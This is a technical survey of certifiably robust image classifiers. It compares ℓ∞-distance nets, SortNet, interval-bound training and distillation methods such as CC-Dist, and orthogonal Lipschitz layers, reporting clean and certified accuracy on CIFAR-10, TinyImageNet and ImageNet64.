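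A full network has one final neuron per class and predicts the class with the smallest distance. As in any network that is 1-Lipschitz in this norm, the certified radius is half the gap between the smallest distance and the next smallest. If those distances are 0.30 and 0.38, the radius is 0.04. Certifying an image at 8/255 requires a gap of more than 0.063, four times the gap required at 2/255.

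Training these networks is hard because only the input that differs most from its weight affects a neuron's output, and the gradient is zero for all the others. Zhang and colleagues found that direct training changed fewer than 1% of the parameters in a full pass through the data. They therefore started with an ordinary p-norm distance at p = 8, in which every input affects the output, raised p gradually to 1,000, and switched to the true maximum for the last passes. They also had to drop the rescaling in batch normalisation, which would break the Lipschitz guarantee, and kept only the subtraction of the mean.

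Their CIFAR-10 network has six fully connected layers, with 5,120 neurons in each hidden layer, and no convolutions. It set the clean accuracy record of 56.80%, with certified accuracy of 33.30%. In October 2021, Zhang and colleagues raised certified accuracy to 40.06% by improving only the training process. Clean accuracy fell by 2.50 points, so this was partly a trade, but certified accuracy rose by more than clean accuracy fell.

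### From the largest difference to a sorted list

A distance neuron uses only one of its inputs in its output, while a neuron in SortNet, the network introduced in *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness*, uses them all. It adds a constant to each input, applies a simple function such as the absolute value, sorts the results from largest to smallest and takes a weighted sum. The absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1. Sorting preserves the guarantee because, when each input changes by at most r, the value at each position in the sorted list also changes by at most r.

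If the whole weight rests on the first place in the list, the neuron outputs the largest absolute difference, and SortNet becomes an ℓ∞-distance net. The practical version spreads the weight geometrically: place i on the list gets (1 − ρ)ρ^(i−1), with ρ between 0 and 1. For the differences 0.3, 0.1 and 0.05 in the example and ρ = 0.5, the output is

0.5 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.125 × 0.05 ≈ 0.181.

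Sorting thousands of values for every neuron would make training too slow, but this choice of weights allows a shortcut. The program deletes each value with probability ρ and outputs the largest one left. In the example it outputs 0.3 half of the time, 0.1 a quarter of the time and 0.05 an eighth of the time, which averages to the same 0.181. A pass through the CIFAR-10 training data took 14 seconds, compared with 70 seconds for IBP with Shi and colleagues' changes on the same type of graphics processor. Certifying the entire test set took 8 seconds.

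*Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks* also includes a theorem on why earlier 1-Lipschitz networks did so badly in the ℓ∞ norm. An ordinary neuron is 1-Lipschitz if the absolute values of its weights add up to at most 1. If such a neuron must detect whether any of d black-or-white inputs is on, and its weights are equal, turning on the first input changes its output by at most 1/d, whereas the maximum of the inputs changes by 1. The theorem extends this to networks of any size built from such neurons and any 1-Lipschitz activation function. For every nontrivial rule that depends only on how many inputs are on, there is a dataset on which these networks cannot certify a radius above 1/(2d), although a radius of 1/2 is possible. For CIFAR-10, which has 3,072 inputs, 1/(2d) is about 0.00016.

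The theorem concerns datasets constructed to prove it, and photographs could be easier. Still, it is consistent with results on MNIST, where most pixels are nearly black or white. An earlier design that sorts values only in pairs certified 2% of MNIST images at radius 0.3, while SortNet certified 93.40%.

### Why SortNet leads at 8/255 and trails at 2/255

The next table compares the two kinds of network, again listing clean accuracy and then certified accuracy. Some of the 1-Lipschitz networks replace the final layer with a small ordinary network, called a head. Interval bounds cover the head, and the Lipschitz guarantee covers the layers below it.

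| Network | 2/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞-distance net, February 2021 | 60.33 / 50.94 | 56.80 / 33.30 |
| The same with an ordinary head | 65.62 / 51.05 | 50.80 / 35.42 |
| SortNet | 65.96 / 56.67 | 54.84 / 40.39 |
| SortNet with an ordinary head | 67.72 / 56.94 | 54.13 / 39.99 |
| CC-Dist | 81.59 / 64.43 | 55.18 / 35.05 |

SortNet loses 11 points of clean accuracy between the smaller radius and 8/255, while CC-Dist loses 26. SortNet therefore leads at 8/255, even though its clean accuracy is much lower at the smaller radius.

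A likely reason is that the two designs make robustness provable in different ways. SortNet's scores can never change faster than its input, and this restriction applies in full whatever the radius, even at 2/255. A ReLU network has no built-in restriction. Its training loss restricts it instead, lightly at 2/255 and almost as much as pure IBP would at 8/255.

Results from the networks with an ordinary head support this. On the 2021 distance net, adding the head raised clean accuracy by 5.29 points at 2/255 and lowered it by 6.00 at 8/255. On SortNet, the gain and loss were smaller, at 1.76 and 0.71 points. Ordinary layers seem to help when the radius is small and hurt when it is large. However, the head may not account for all of the difference on the distance net, because the version with a head was trained on an interval loss and the version without one on a hinge loss, which stops decreasing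 once an image's margin is large enough.

SortNet's lack of convolutions probably hurts it too, most of all at 2/255. A convolution applies the same small pattern detector across the whole picture, while fully connected networks must learn each position separately and are generally poor at classifying photographs. The SortNet paper leaves convolutional versions as an open question. If the architecture keeps SortNet's clean accuracy near 55%, that limit has little to do with the one on ReLU networks, and the two figures agree by coincidence.

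### Do the limits of interval analysis explain the stall?

De Palma suspects that ReLU networks have fundamental limitations at this radius. Some theorems seem to say so, but their assumptions matter.

Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, proved that for any ReLU network classifying just three points, there is a valid robustness statement about those points that interval analysis cannot prove. That statement can differ from one network to another. In practice, people fix the radius first and then look for a network, and an earlier theorem from the same group is encouraging for that approach. Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2020), in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks*, showed that for any continuous function, there is a ReLU network whose interval bounds are arbitrarily close to the function's true range on every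 box.

For CIFAR-10, this means intervals do not rule out a perfect score on the images in the dataset. The boxes around differently labelled images are far from overlapping at this radius, so a continuous function can separate them all. By the 2020 theorem, intervals can then prove that some ReLU network separates them too. But the theorem does not establish how large that network is, whether gradient descent would find it, or how it would classify new images. Mirman, Baader and Vechev have a stronger impossibility result, in which the radius is fixed before the network is chosen, but it covers only networks with a single hidden layer.

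More precise bounds have limits as well. The maximum of two inputs can be written for a ReLU network as

max(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

If both inputs range from 0 to 1, intervals give 0 to 1 for the ReLU term and 0 to 2 for the sum, although the maximum never exceeds 1. Baader and colleagues (2024), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, proved that no rewriting removes this kind of error on every box, even with Wong and Kolter's triangular bounds on each neuron. A distance neuron avoids the error. With a pattern of (−10, −10) and b = −10, the inputs 0.4 and 0.7 give distances of 10.4 and 10.7 and an output of 0.7. The neuron's bounds on the whole box are exactly 0 to 1.

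This advantage of distance neurons may partly explain why SortNet certifies five points more than any ReLU network. But it doesn't prove that ReLU networks can't get past 35%, because the theorem is about exact bounds everywhere, and certifying an image requires only a margin above zero on one box. A complete verifier can also split the problem until the error in the bounds disappears.

These theorems don't explain the clean accuracy either. SortNet certifies an image using half the output margin, without interval bounds, triangle relaxations or branch and bound, and its clean accuracy is within half a point of CC-Dist's. Something else must be limiting SortNet. The expressive power of distance neurons isn't the obstacle in principle, because Zhang and colleagues proved in their February 2021 paper that deep enough ℓ∞-distance nets can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function. The proof doesn't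 cover what those nets can learn from CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images.

### Is the threat itself too hard?

Judging by attacks, a classifier can be robust to perturbations of 8/255 on about 40% of images and still have much higher clean accuracy than certified classifiers do. De Palma's teacher and the EDAC network were adversarially trained, so they faced the same threat but didn't have to be provably robust. They withstand attacks on about 42% of images, only slightly more than SortNet certifies, but they classify more than 78% of unperturbed images correctly. Even a small network trained without extra data can reach this combination.

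The teacher's 42% robust accuracy under AutoAttack is unproven, since De Palma's verifier certified none of the images it tried on that network. But the true figure could be far lower only if AutoAttack missed harmful perturbations on a large share of images, and nothing in its record on this kind of network suggests errors that large.

In *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, Zhang and Sun (2024) claim that certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 cannot exceed 67.49%. They base this ceiling on the Bayes error, the error rate that even an ideal classifier has because the classes overlap, as when the same blurred picture could show a cat or a dog. They argue that requiring robustness in effect spreads each image over its neighbourhood, which makes the classes overlap more. They compare the ceiling with results of 53.89% and 62.84%, both at radius 2/255, so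 the ceiling is for that radius too.

No certified network contradicts that ceiling, since the best certified accuracy at 2/255 is 65.08%. Measured adversarial accuracies are harder to reconcile with it. If overlap between the classes limits every classifier, it also limits adversarially trained ones, but De Palma's CNN7 teacher withstands attacks on 73.26% of images at 2/255. The leading network on RobustBench withstands them on 73.71% at 8/255, four times the radius. For the ceiling to hold, AutoAttack would have to overstate that network's robustness by at least 6.2 points. The adapted attack on the second-placed network lowered its score by 2.2 points.

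The calculation also has to infer overlap from an estimate of how images are distributed between those in the dataset, because the boxes around the actual images don't overlap. That estimate is fragile with 3,072 dimensions and 50,000 training images. And a limit on robust accuracy isn't a limit on clean accuracy. Even if no classifier could be robust on more than 40% of images at 8/255, a classifier could still label 90% of unaltered images correctly.

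### How much of the gap has closed?

As at 2/255, the baselines are the undefended CNN7, with 91.27% clean accuracy, and De Palma's adversarially trained teacher, with 78.16% at this radius. Gaps are in percentage points.

| Certified network | Gap to undefended CNN7 | Gap to adversarially trained CNN7 |
|---|---|---|
| Convex outer bound, 2018 | 62.60 | 49.49 |
| IBP, 2018 | 40.28 | 27.17 |
| ℓ∞-distance net, February 2021 | 34.47 | 21.36 |
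| SortNet, 2022 | 36.43 | 23.32 |
| CC-Dist, 2026 | 36.09 | 22.98 |

CC-Dist has closed 42% of the clean-accuracy gap between the convex outer bound and the undefended network, and 54% of the gap to the adversarially trained one. SortNet has closed 42% and 53%. These figures overstate later progress, because the convex outer bound's clean accuracy was so low and IBP made most of the gain in the same year. Relative to the 2018 IBP network, CC-Dist has closed 10% and 15% of the gaps, and SortNet 10% and 14%. Certified accuracy also rose from both starting points.

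The gap between the undefended network's clean accuracy and each network's certified accuracy breaks down as follows. SortNet was tested with a 100-step PGD attack, which is weaker than AutoAttack, so its middle figure may be slightly too low and its last figure slightly too high.

| | CC-Dist | SortNet |
|---|---|---|
| Lost clean accuracy | 36.09 | 36.43 |
| Correct, but an attack succeeds | 18.78 | 13.34 |
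| Withstands the attack, but no proof | 1.35 | 1.11 |
| Total | 56.22 | 50.88 |

At 2/255, missing proofs accounted for 6.19 points of CC-Dist's shortfall. At 8/255, even a perfect verifier would add at most 1.35 points to CC-Dist's certified accuracy and 1.11 to SortNet's. Almost two thirds of CC-Dist's shortfall at 8/255, and more than two thirds of SortNet's, comes from images that the certified network misclassifies even without an attack, although the undefended CNN7's accuracy shows that a small network can classify them correctly.

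## How large is the cost on TinyImageNet and 64×64 ImageNet?

The standard ℓ∞ radius on both datasets is 1/255, so each value in an 8-bit image can change by at most 1. Even at this radius, certifiably robust classifiers lose clean accuracy. On TinyImageNet, De Palma's distillation method, CC-Dist, averages 43.86% clean and 27.61% certified accuracy over six runs. Its clean accuracy is about 4 points below that of an undefended CNN7. On ImageNet64, it averages 28.62% clean and 14.12% certified accuracy, and its clean accuracy is almost 12 points below that of its adversarially trained teacher.

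### The record since 2018

Gowal and colleagues trained the first certified network on ImageNet64 in 2018. It reached 15.96% clean accuracy and 6.13% certified accuracy on 10,000 validation images, while an undefended network of the same design reached 51.16% clean accuracy. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) reported the first TinyImageNet results from a method with bounds tighter than interval bounds.

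The table lists clean accuracy, then certified accuracy, in per cent. Exp-IBP comes from the same 2024 paper as MTL-IBP and CC-IBP, and averages the logarithms of the attack loss and the interval loss. The last CC-IBP row and the CC-Dist row show means of six runs.

| Method | Year | TinyImageNet | ImageNet64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP, Gowal and colleagues | 2018 | – | 15.96 / 6.13 |
| CROWN-IBP, Xu and colleagues, WideResNet | 2020 | 27.82 / 15.86 | 16.23 / 8.73 |
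| IBP, Shi and colleagues | 2021 | 25.92 / 17.87 | – |
| SortNet | 2022 | 25.69 / 18.18 | 14.79 / 9.54 |
| SABR | 2023 | 28.85 / 20.46 | – |
| STAPS | 2023 | 28.98 / 22.16 | – |
| SABR, rerun for the Exp-IBP paper | 2024 | 38.68 / 25.85 | 20.33 / 12.39 |
| MTL-IBP | 2024 | 37.56 / 26.09 | – |
| Exp-IBP | 2024 | 38.71 / 26.18 | 22.73 / 13.30 |
| MTL-IBP, tuned by Mao and colleagues | 2025 | 35.97 / 27.73 | – |
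| CC-IBP, retuned by De Palma | 2026 | 41.31 / 26.45 | 26.41 / 13.56 |
| CC-Dist | 2026 | 43.86 / 27.61 | 28.62 / 14.12 |
| AD-CERT | 2026 | 40.06 / 28.19 | – |

Almost all of the gain in clean accuracy on both datasets came in 2024 or later. On TinyImageNet, clean accuracy rose by about one point between 2020 and 2023, while certified accuracy rose by more than six. On ImageNet64, clean accuracy stayed between 14.79% and 16.23% from 2018 to 2022.

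SortNet, which leads on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, has the lowest clean accuracy in both columns. This is consistent with its CIFAR-10 results, where its built-in limit on how fast scores can change was a handicap at the smaller radius.

Mao and colleagues attribute a CROWN-IBP result of 25.62% clean and 17.93% certified accuracy on TinyImageNet to the 2020 paper. No network in that paper's results has those figures, so they probably come from a later rerun. The table uses the figures from the 2020 paper.

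### What more classes do to training

Certifying an image requires proving that the correct class outscores every other class. That takes 9 comparisons on CIFAR-10, 199 on TinyImageNet and 999 on ImageNet64, and the image isn't certified if any one of them is unproven. More classes also lower the certified accuracy of a classifier that always predicts the same class. Such a classifier is perfectly robust, and it scores 10% on CIFAR-10, 0.5% on TinyImageNet and 0.1% on ImageNet64.

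Interval bounds scale well to many classes because they need only two numbers per neuron, regardless of the number of classes. CROWN-IBP works backwards from the output and needs a separate set of coefficients for each margin, so its time and memory grow with the number of classes. When Xu and colleagues tried CROWN-IBP on TinyImageNet with four GPUs, all four of their networks ran out of memory.

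Their solution, loss fusion, bounds the loss itself instead of the margins. If mⱼ is the margin over rival class j, the cross-entropy loss is

ln(1 + Σ e^(−mⱼ)),

where the sum runs over all the rivals. The older approach finds the smallest possible value of each margin and puts all of these values into the formula. Loss fusion treats the sum as the network's only output and computes one upper bound for it, so a single backward pass is enough for any number of classes.

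The fused bound can also be tighter. Suppose there are two rivals and the allowed perturbations can make their margins 1 + t and 1 − t, for any t from −1 to 1. Either margin can fall to 0, so the older approach sets both to 0 and bounds the loss by ln(1 + 1 + 1) = 1.10. But the margins can't both be 0, because they always add up to 2. Loss fusion replaces the curve e^(−m) between m = 0 and m = 2 with the straight line that joins its ends, 1 − 0.432m. Adding the lines for the two margins gives 2 − 0.432 × 2 = 1.135, so the loss is at most ln(2.135) = 0.76, which is exactly the worst case in this example. Xu and colleagues prove that the fused bound is never looser than the older one when both start from the same ranges for the margins.

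With loss fusion, one pass through the TinyImageNet training data took 163 seconds on a CNN7, compared with 112 seconds for IBP and 57 for ordinary training. The accuracy gains over IBP were small. On a WideResNet, clean accuracy rose from 26.46% to 27.82% and certified accuracy from 14.85% to 15.86%. On a CNN7, clean accuracy rose by 0.12 points, to 21.58%. The choice of network mattered more than the choice of bound, since with loss fusion the WideResNet's clean accuracy was 6.24 points higher than the CNN7's.

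CROWN-IBP, which uses the tighter bound, still beat IBP on TinyImageNet after later tuning. Mao and colleagues obtained 28.44% clean and 22.14% certified accuracy with CROWN-IBP, and 26.77% and 19.82% with IBP. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, their IBP network did better on both measures. The rule that training with looser bounds produces better networks therefore doesn't hold at the small radius used for TinyImageNet, although both methods are now far behind those that combine interval bounds with adversarial attacks.

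### Why verification takes up to two weeks

Gowal and colleagues certified their ImageNet64 network with interval bounds alone because a complete verifier was too slow for it. Some of the later rise in certified accuracy may therefore come from better verification.

De Palma does use a complete verifier. Instead of running it once for each rival class, he adds a small ReLU network that computes the smallest margin, and the verifier has to prove that this one number is positive. The smaller of two margins a and b is

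a − ReLU(a − b),

so finding the smallest of 999 margins this way takes 998 extra neurons, each of which the verifier might have to split. To avoid most of them, he first computes quick bounds and drops every rival whose margin they already show to be positive. Only the rivals still in doubt go to the full search.

The ImageNet64 verification still took roughly 12 days on one graphics processor. Extrapolating from the first 500 images gives an estimate of 14 days for CC-Dist.

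| CC-Dist network | Images | Estimated total time | Average per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 10,000 | 3 hours | 1 second |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 10,000 | 30 hours | 11 seconds |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 10,000 | 3.2 days | 28 seconds |
| ImageNet64, 1/255 | 50,000 | 14 days | 24 seconds |

Verification takes longer on ImageNet64 than on TinyImageNet mainly because ImageNet64 has five times as many evaluation images, not because it has five times as many classes. There is also a difference in time per image, but it is hidden in averages over all images because those include images that need no proof, either because the network misclassifies them or because an attack succeeds. Among images that survive an attack, the average is a little over two minutes on ImageNet64, about a minute and a half on TinyImageNet and 16 seconds on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. Images in the first two datasets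 have four times as many pixels as CIFAR-10 images, which probably contributes to the longer searches.

Distillation makes verification take longer. Verifying CC-IBP, which has no teacher, takes an estimated 9 days on ImageNet64 and 1.9 days on TinyImageNet. Training takes less time than verification on both datasets. On ImageNet64, training took 3.7 days for the CC-Dist network and 1.3 days for the teacher.

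### How much came from lowering α?

About half of the clean accuracy gained since 2024 came from changing training settings, before a teacher network was added. In CC-IBP, α sets the weight of the interval bounds in the training loss. The 2024 paper that introduced the method used 0.01 on TinyImageNet and 0.05 on ImageNet64, and De Palma lowered these to 0.003 and 0.005. The results below are for single networks.

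| Step | TinyImageNet | ImageNet64 |
|---|---|---|
| Exp-IBP, best loss in the 2024 paper | 38.71 / 26.18 | 22.73 / 13.30 |
| CC-IBP with lower α, no teacher | 41.28 / 26.53 | 25.94 / 13.69 |
| CC-Dist | 43.78 / 27.88 | 28.17 / 13.96 |

On TinyImageNet, retuning added 2.57 points of clean accuracy and distillation added 2.50. On ImageNet64, the gains were 3.21 and 2.23 points. Certified accuracy also rose slightly at each step. The ImageNet64 network's penultimate layer is twice as wide as in the 2024 paper, so retuning α may not account for all of the 3.21-point gain.

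As on CIFAR-10, lowering α makes training shrink useful weights less, but if α is too low, the verifier can prove robustness for fewer images. Melis and colleagues trained AD-CERT on TinyImageNet with eight values of α from 0.05 down to 0.0005. As α fell, clean and adversarial accuracy rose, while certified accuracy rose at first and then dropped steeply. De Palma chose α for CC-IBP by lowering it until just before certified accuracy began to fall.

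Retuning also removed nearly all the differences between methods on TinyImageNet. The two right-hand columns below show means over six runs for CC-IBP and four for each of the other methods.

| Method | As first published | Retuned, no teacher | Retuned, with a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| SABR | 28.85 / 20.46 | 41.13 / 26.46 | 43.92 / 27.31 |
| MTL-IBP | 37.56 / 26.09 | 41.20 / 26.37 | 43.85 / 27.26 |
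| CC-IBP | – | 41.31 / 26.45 | 43.86 / 27.61 |
| IBP-R | – | 41.10 / 25.95 | 44.19 / 27.02 |

SABR gained more than 12 points of clean accuracy with no change to its basic idea. Without a teacher, the four methods are within 0.21 points of each other in clean accuracy, less than the variation between training runs. MTL-IBP's original lead of almost 9 points over SABR therefore came from how lightly each method used interval bounds, and is little evidence of a difference between the two losses.

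The gain from distillation is better established on TinyImageNet than on ImageNet64. On TinyImageNet, distillation raised clean accuracy by between 2.5 and 3.1 points for all four methods, several times the uncertainty in the means. On ImageNet64, only CC-IBP has been tested with and without distillation. Its mean clean accuracy rose by 2.21 points, but training runs varied so much that the two 95% confidence intervals, each extending nearly a point either side of the mean, are only about a third of a point apart.

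### Certified accuracy against clean accuracy on TinyImageNet

AD-CERT has the highest certified accuracy on TinyImageNet, 28.19%, but its clean accuracy is lower than that of the retuned CC-IBP trained without a teacher. It certifies 58 more of the 10,000 images than CC-Dist does on average, but misclassifies 380 more when the images are unperturbed.

The MTL-IBP network that Mao and colleagues tuned has 27.73% certified and 35.97% clean accuracy. CC-Dist's mean certified accuracy is 0.12 points lower, well within the sampling error, and its clean accuracy is 7.89 points higher. This is real progress on clean accuracy, but the claim that CC-Dist beats all earlier work on both measures depends on the single network with 27.88% certified accuracy.

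CC-Dist's certified accuracy was much lower when Melis and colleagues retrained it in their own set-up, as it had been on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. It reached 23.57%, about 4 points below the original figure, while its clean accuracy (43.79%) and adversarial accuracy (32.66%) were close to the originals. The verifier failed to settle about 9% of all images, roughly twice the share in the original runs. In the same comparison, AD-CERT reached 41.38% clean and 27.68% certified accuracy with an untuned weight on one part of the loss. Chance is unlikely to explain CC-Dist's drop on two datasets, but the results don't show whether the teacher, the training code or the verifier is responsible.

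When De Palma replaced the CNN7 teacher with the more accurate PreActResNet18, the student's clean accuracy fell from 44.08% to 43.03% and its certified accuracy from 27.40% to 26.09%. The new teacher had trained for 30 passes through the data instead of 100, so longer training might change the result.

### How much of the gap has closed?

The starting points are the 2020 WideResNet on TinyImageNet, with 27.82% clean accuracy, and the 2018 network on ImageNet64, with 15.96%. The WideResNet-10-10 baselines are the undefended and adversarially trained networks that Gowal and colleagues trained. Gaps are in percentage points.

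| Dataset and baseline | Baseline's clean accuracy | First gap | Gap for CC-Dist | Share closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet, undefended CNN7 | 47.96 | 20.14 | 4.10 | 80% |
| TinyImageNet, adversarially trained CNN7 | 47.18 | 19.36 | 3.32 | 83% |
| TinyImageNet, adversarially trained PreActResNet18 | 50.90 | 23.08 | 7.04 | 69% |
| ImageNet64, adversarially trained CNN7 | 40.30 | 24.34 | 11.68 | 52% |
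| ImageNet64, adversarially trained WideResNet-10-10 | 48.48 | 32.52 | 19.86 | 39% |
| ImageNet64, undefended WideResNet-10-10 | 51.16 | 35.20 | 22.54 | 36% |

AD-CERT has closed 61% of the gap to the undefended CNN7 on TinyImageNet.

The 80% for CC-Dist is accurate but flattering, because CNN7 is a weak classifier on this dataset. The undefended WideResNet-10-10, with only 8 million weights, is more accurate on 1,000 classes than the undefended CNN7 is on 200, although it had more than twice as many training images per class. Large undefended networks are much more accurate still. Gowal and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that one had already reached 83.9% on ImageNet, though with full-size images.

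The next table breaks down the gap between an undefended network's clean accuracy and each certified network's certified accuracy. The undefended network is the CNN7 on TinyImageNet and the WideResNet-10-10 on ImageNet64.

| | TinyImageNet, CC-Dist | TinyImageNet, AD-CERT | ImageNet64, CC-Dist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost clean accuracy | 4.10 | 7.90 | 22.54 |
| Correct, but an attack succeeds | 11.56 | 8.92 | 10.27 |
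| Withstands the attack, but no proof | 4.69 | 2.95 | 4.23 |
| Total | 20.35 | 19.77 | 37.04 |

Robustness against attacks accounts for little of the lost clean accuracy at this radius. Adversarial training lowered the WideResNet-10-10's clean accuracy by 2.68 points, and the CNN7 teacher on TinyImageNet is only 0.78 points less accurate than its undefended counterpart. Most of the 22.54 points on ImageNet64 therefore come from the need to prove robustness and from differences between the two architectures. The CNN7 teacher helps separate these two causes, because it has the same design as the certified network and is still 11.68 points more accurate.

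The ImageNet64 student keeps 71% of its teacher's clean accuracy, the same share as on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where the radius is eight times as large. On TinyImageNet and on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the student keeps more than 92%. Heavy interval training, which explains the loss at 8/255 (α = 0.5), can't explain the loss on ImageNet64, where α is 0.005. Network size is a more plausible cause, since a CNN7 that has to distinguish 1,000 classes may have little capacity left for keeping its bounds tight.

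## How much clean accuracy do networks certified against ℓ2 perturbations give up?

At ℓ2 radius 36/255 on CIFAR-10, the most accurate certified network trained without extra data has 85.0% clean accuracy, almost 10 points less than an undefended WideResNet-28-10. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports its certified accuracy as 73.2%. In 2021, a leading certified network had 74.6% clean and 61.4% certified accuracy, so both figures have risen by more than 10 points. At 108/255, however, a 2022 network with only 71.6% clean accuracy still has the highest certified accuracy.

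### From a margin to a certified radius

In a network that is 1-Lipschitz in the ℓ2 norm, the certified radius is the margin between the two highest scores, divided by √2. To certify an image at a radius of 36/255, 72/255 or 108/255, the network needs a margin of about 0.20, 0.40 or 0.60.

An invented network with two inputs returns them unchanged as its scores for "cat" and "dog". An image with values 0.9 and 0.4 has a margin of 0.5, so its certified radius is 0.5/√2 = 0.354, or about 90/255. The nearest tie is at 0.65 and 0.65, which an attacker reaches by lowering the first value by 0.25 and raising the second by 0.25. That perturbation has length √(0.25² + 0.25²) = 0.354, the same as the certified radius, so the certificate is exact in this case.

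### Why multiplying layer bounds is loose

Computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a general network is NP-hard (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*). Designers instead multiply the constants of the layers, which gives an upper bound. A linear layer's constant is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector.

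Suppose the invented network has two layers, the first of which doubles the first value and halves the second, while the next halves the first and doubles the second. Together they change nothing, so the true Lipschitz constant is still 1. But each layer can double the length of some vector, so the product bound is 2 × 2 = 4. Using that bound cuts the certified radius from 0.354 to 0.088, or about 23/255, which is too small to certify the image even at 36/255. The bound is exact only when the direction one layer stretches most is also the direction the next layer stretches most, which is not true here and is rarely exactly true in a real network.

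Dividing each layer's weights by its Lipschitz constant leaves the certified radius at 0.088. The product bound drops to 1, but the scores and the margin between them shrink to a quarter of their size.

An orthogonal layer avoids the problem because it only rotates or reflects its input, so every vector keeps its length. A stack of orthogonal layers also preserves length, so the product bound of 1 is exact for the whole stack. Between the layers, a ReLU activation never increases a distance, but it erases all differences between negative inputs. Most Lipschitz networks instead use MaxMin, which sorts the values within each pair of inputs and so preserves the vector's length.

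### The record since 2021

The tables cover networks trained without generated or other extra images and give all accuracies in per cent. Most figures come from comparisons by Lai and colleagues and from those in the LipNeXt paper. The GloRo and Local-Lip figures come from *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (Hu, Leino and colleagues, 2024).

| CIFAR-10 network | Year | Weights (millions) | Clean | Certified, 36/255 | Certified, 72/255 | Certified, 108/255 |
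|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley Large | 2021 | 21 | 74.6 | 61.4 | 46.4 | 32.1 |
| GloRo | 2021 | – | 77.0 | 58.4 | – | – |
| Local-Lip | 2021 | – | 77.4 | 60.7 | 39.0 | 20.4 |
| SOC-20 | 2022 | 27 | 76.3 | 62.6 | 48.7 | 36.0 |
| LOT-20 | 2022 | 18 | 77.1 | 64.3 | 49.5 | 36.3 |
| CPL XL | 2022 | 236 | 78.5 | 64.4 | 48.0 | 33.0 |
| SOC-20, later variant | 2022 | 40 | 79.1 | 66.5 | 52.5 | 38.1 |
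| AOL Large | 2022 | 136 | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
| SLL X-Large | 2023 | 236 | 73.3 | 64.8 | 55.7 | 47.1 |
| LiResNet | 2024 | 83 | 81.0 | 69.8 | 56.3 | 42.9 |
| BRONet-L | 2025 | 68 | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| LipNeXt, smaller | 2026 | 64 | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| LipNeXt, larger | 2026 | 256 | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |

| TinyImageNet network | Year | Weights (millions) | Clean | Certified, 36/255 | Certified, 72/255 | Certified, 108/255 |
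|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloRo | 2021 | – | 35.5 | 22.4 | – | – |
| Local-Lip | 2021 | – | 36.9 | 23.4 | 12.7 | 6.1 |
| SLL X-Large | 2023 | 1,100 | 32.1 | 23.2 | 16.8 | 12.0 |
| Sandwich | 2023 | 39 | 33.4 | 24.7 | 18.1 | 13.4 |
| LiResNet | 2024 | 83 | 40.9 | 26.2 | 15.7 | 8.9 |
| BRONet | 2025 | 75 | 41.2 | 29.0 | 19.0 | 12.1 |
| LipNeXt, smaller | 2026 | 64 | 42.5 | 32.0 | 21.8 | 15.2 |
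| LipNeXt, larger | 2026 | 256 | 45.5 | 35.0 | 25.9 | 18.0 |

These networks give weaker guarantees against ℓ∞ perturbations than networks certified in that norm. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ2 certificate needs a radius of about 111/255 to cover every perturbation allowed at ℓ∞ 2/255. AOL Large certifies 49.0% of images at the slightly smaller radius of 108/255, 15 points less than CC-Dist certifies directly at ℓ∞ 2/255.

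### From penalties to orthogonal layers

Early methods tried to keep the Lipschitz constant small by adding terms to the training loss. Brau and colleagues trace the approach to Parseval networks (2017), which added a penalty on the distance between WᵀW and the identity matrix for each weight matrix W. This distance is zero only if W is orthogonal, but training minimises it together with the rest of the loss, so W gets close to orthogonal but is not guaranteed to be exactly orthogonal. In 2018, Tsuzuku and colleagues built the certificate into the loss with Lipschitz-margin training, which encourages a margin large enough to certify the image under the current bound on the network's Lipschitz constant.

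GloRo (2021) does this by adding an extra class to the network's output. The extra class's score is the runner-up's score plus √2·L·ε, where L is the bound on the network's Lipschitz constant and ε is the target radius. If the extra class has the highest score, the network cannot certify the image. For the image with scores of 0.9 and 0.4, L = 1 and ε = 36/255, the extra class scores 0.6, so the network can certify the image. At 108/255 the extra class scores 1.0, so it cannot. Training with ordinary cross-entropy on all the classes, including the extra one, pushes the network towards predictions that are both correct and certified. Local-Lip, from the same year, uses a Lipschitz bound that only has to hold near the image being certified, so it can be smaller than a bound that holds everywhere.

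Cayley layers are orthogonal by construction. They start from a skew-symmetric matrix V, one whose transpose is −V, and compute

W = (I − V)(I + V)⁻¹,

which is always orthogonal. The optimiser can change the entries of V freely without breaking the guarantee. For a convolution, the program first applies a Fourier transform, which turns a convolution with wrap-around edges into a separate matrix multiplication at each frequency, and makes each of those matrices orthogonal.

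SOC uses the matrix exponential instead, because exp(V) is also orthogonal when V is skew-symmetric. It approximates the exponential with the first terms of a series. LOT computes (VVᵀ)^(−1/2)·V, which requires computing a matrix square root iteratively. Both methods need many steps for every layer, which limited the size of the networks researchers could train.

AOL (2022) uses almost orthogonal layers, which take less computation than exactly orthogonal ones. It divides column i of a weight matrix V by the square root of Σⱼ |VᵀV|ᵢⱼ, a sum that grows as the column overlaps more with the others. For example, the columns (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) both have length 1 but overlap, so the sum is 1 + 0.6 = 1.6 for each, and AOL multiplies both by 1/√1.6 ≈ 0.79. The resulting layer preserves length in one direction and halves it in another. If these columns were perpendicular, AOL would leave them unchanged.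 Training can therefore keep more of the margin by making the columns perpendicular, and according to the LipNeXt paper, AOL layers do end up nearly orthogonal.

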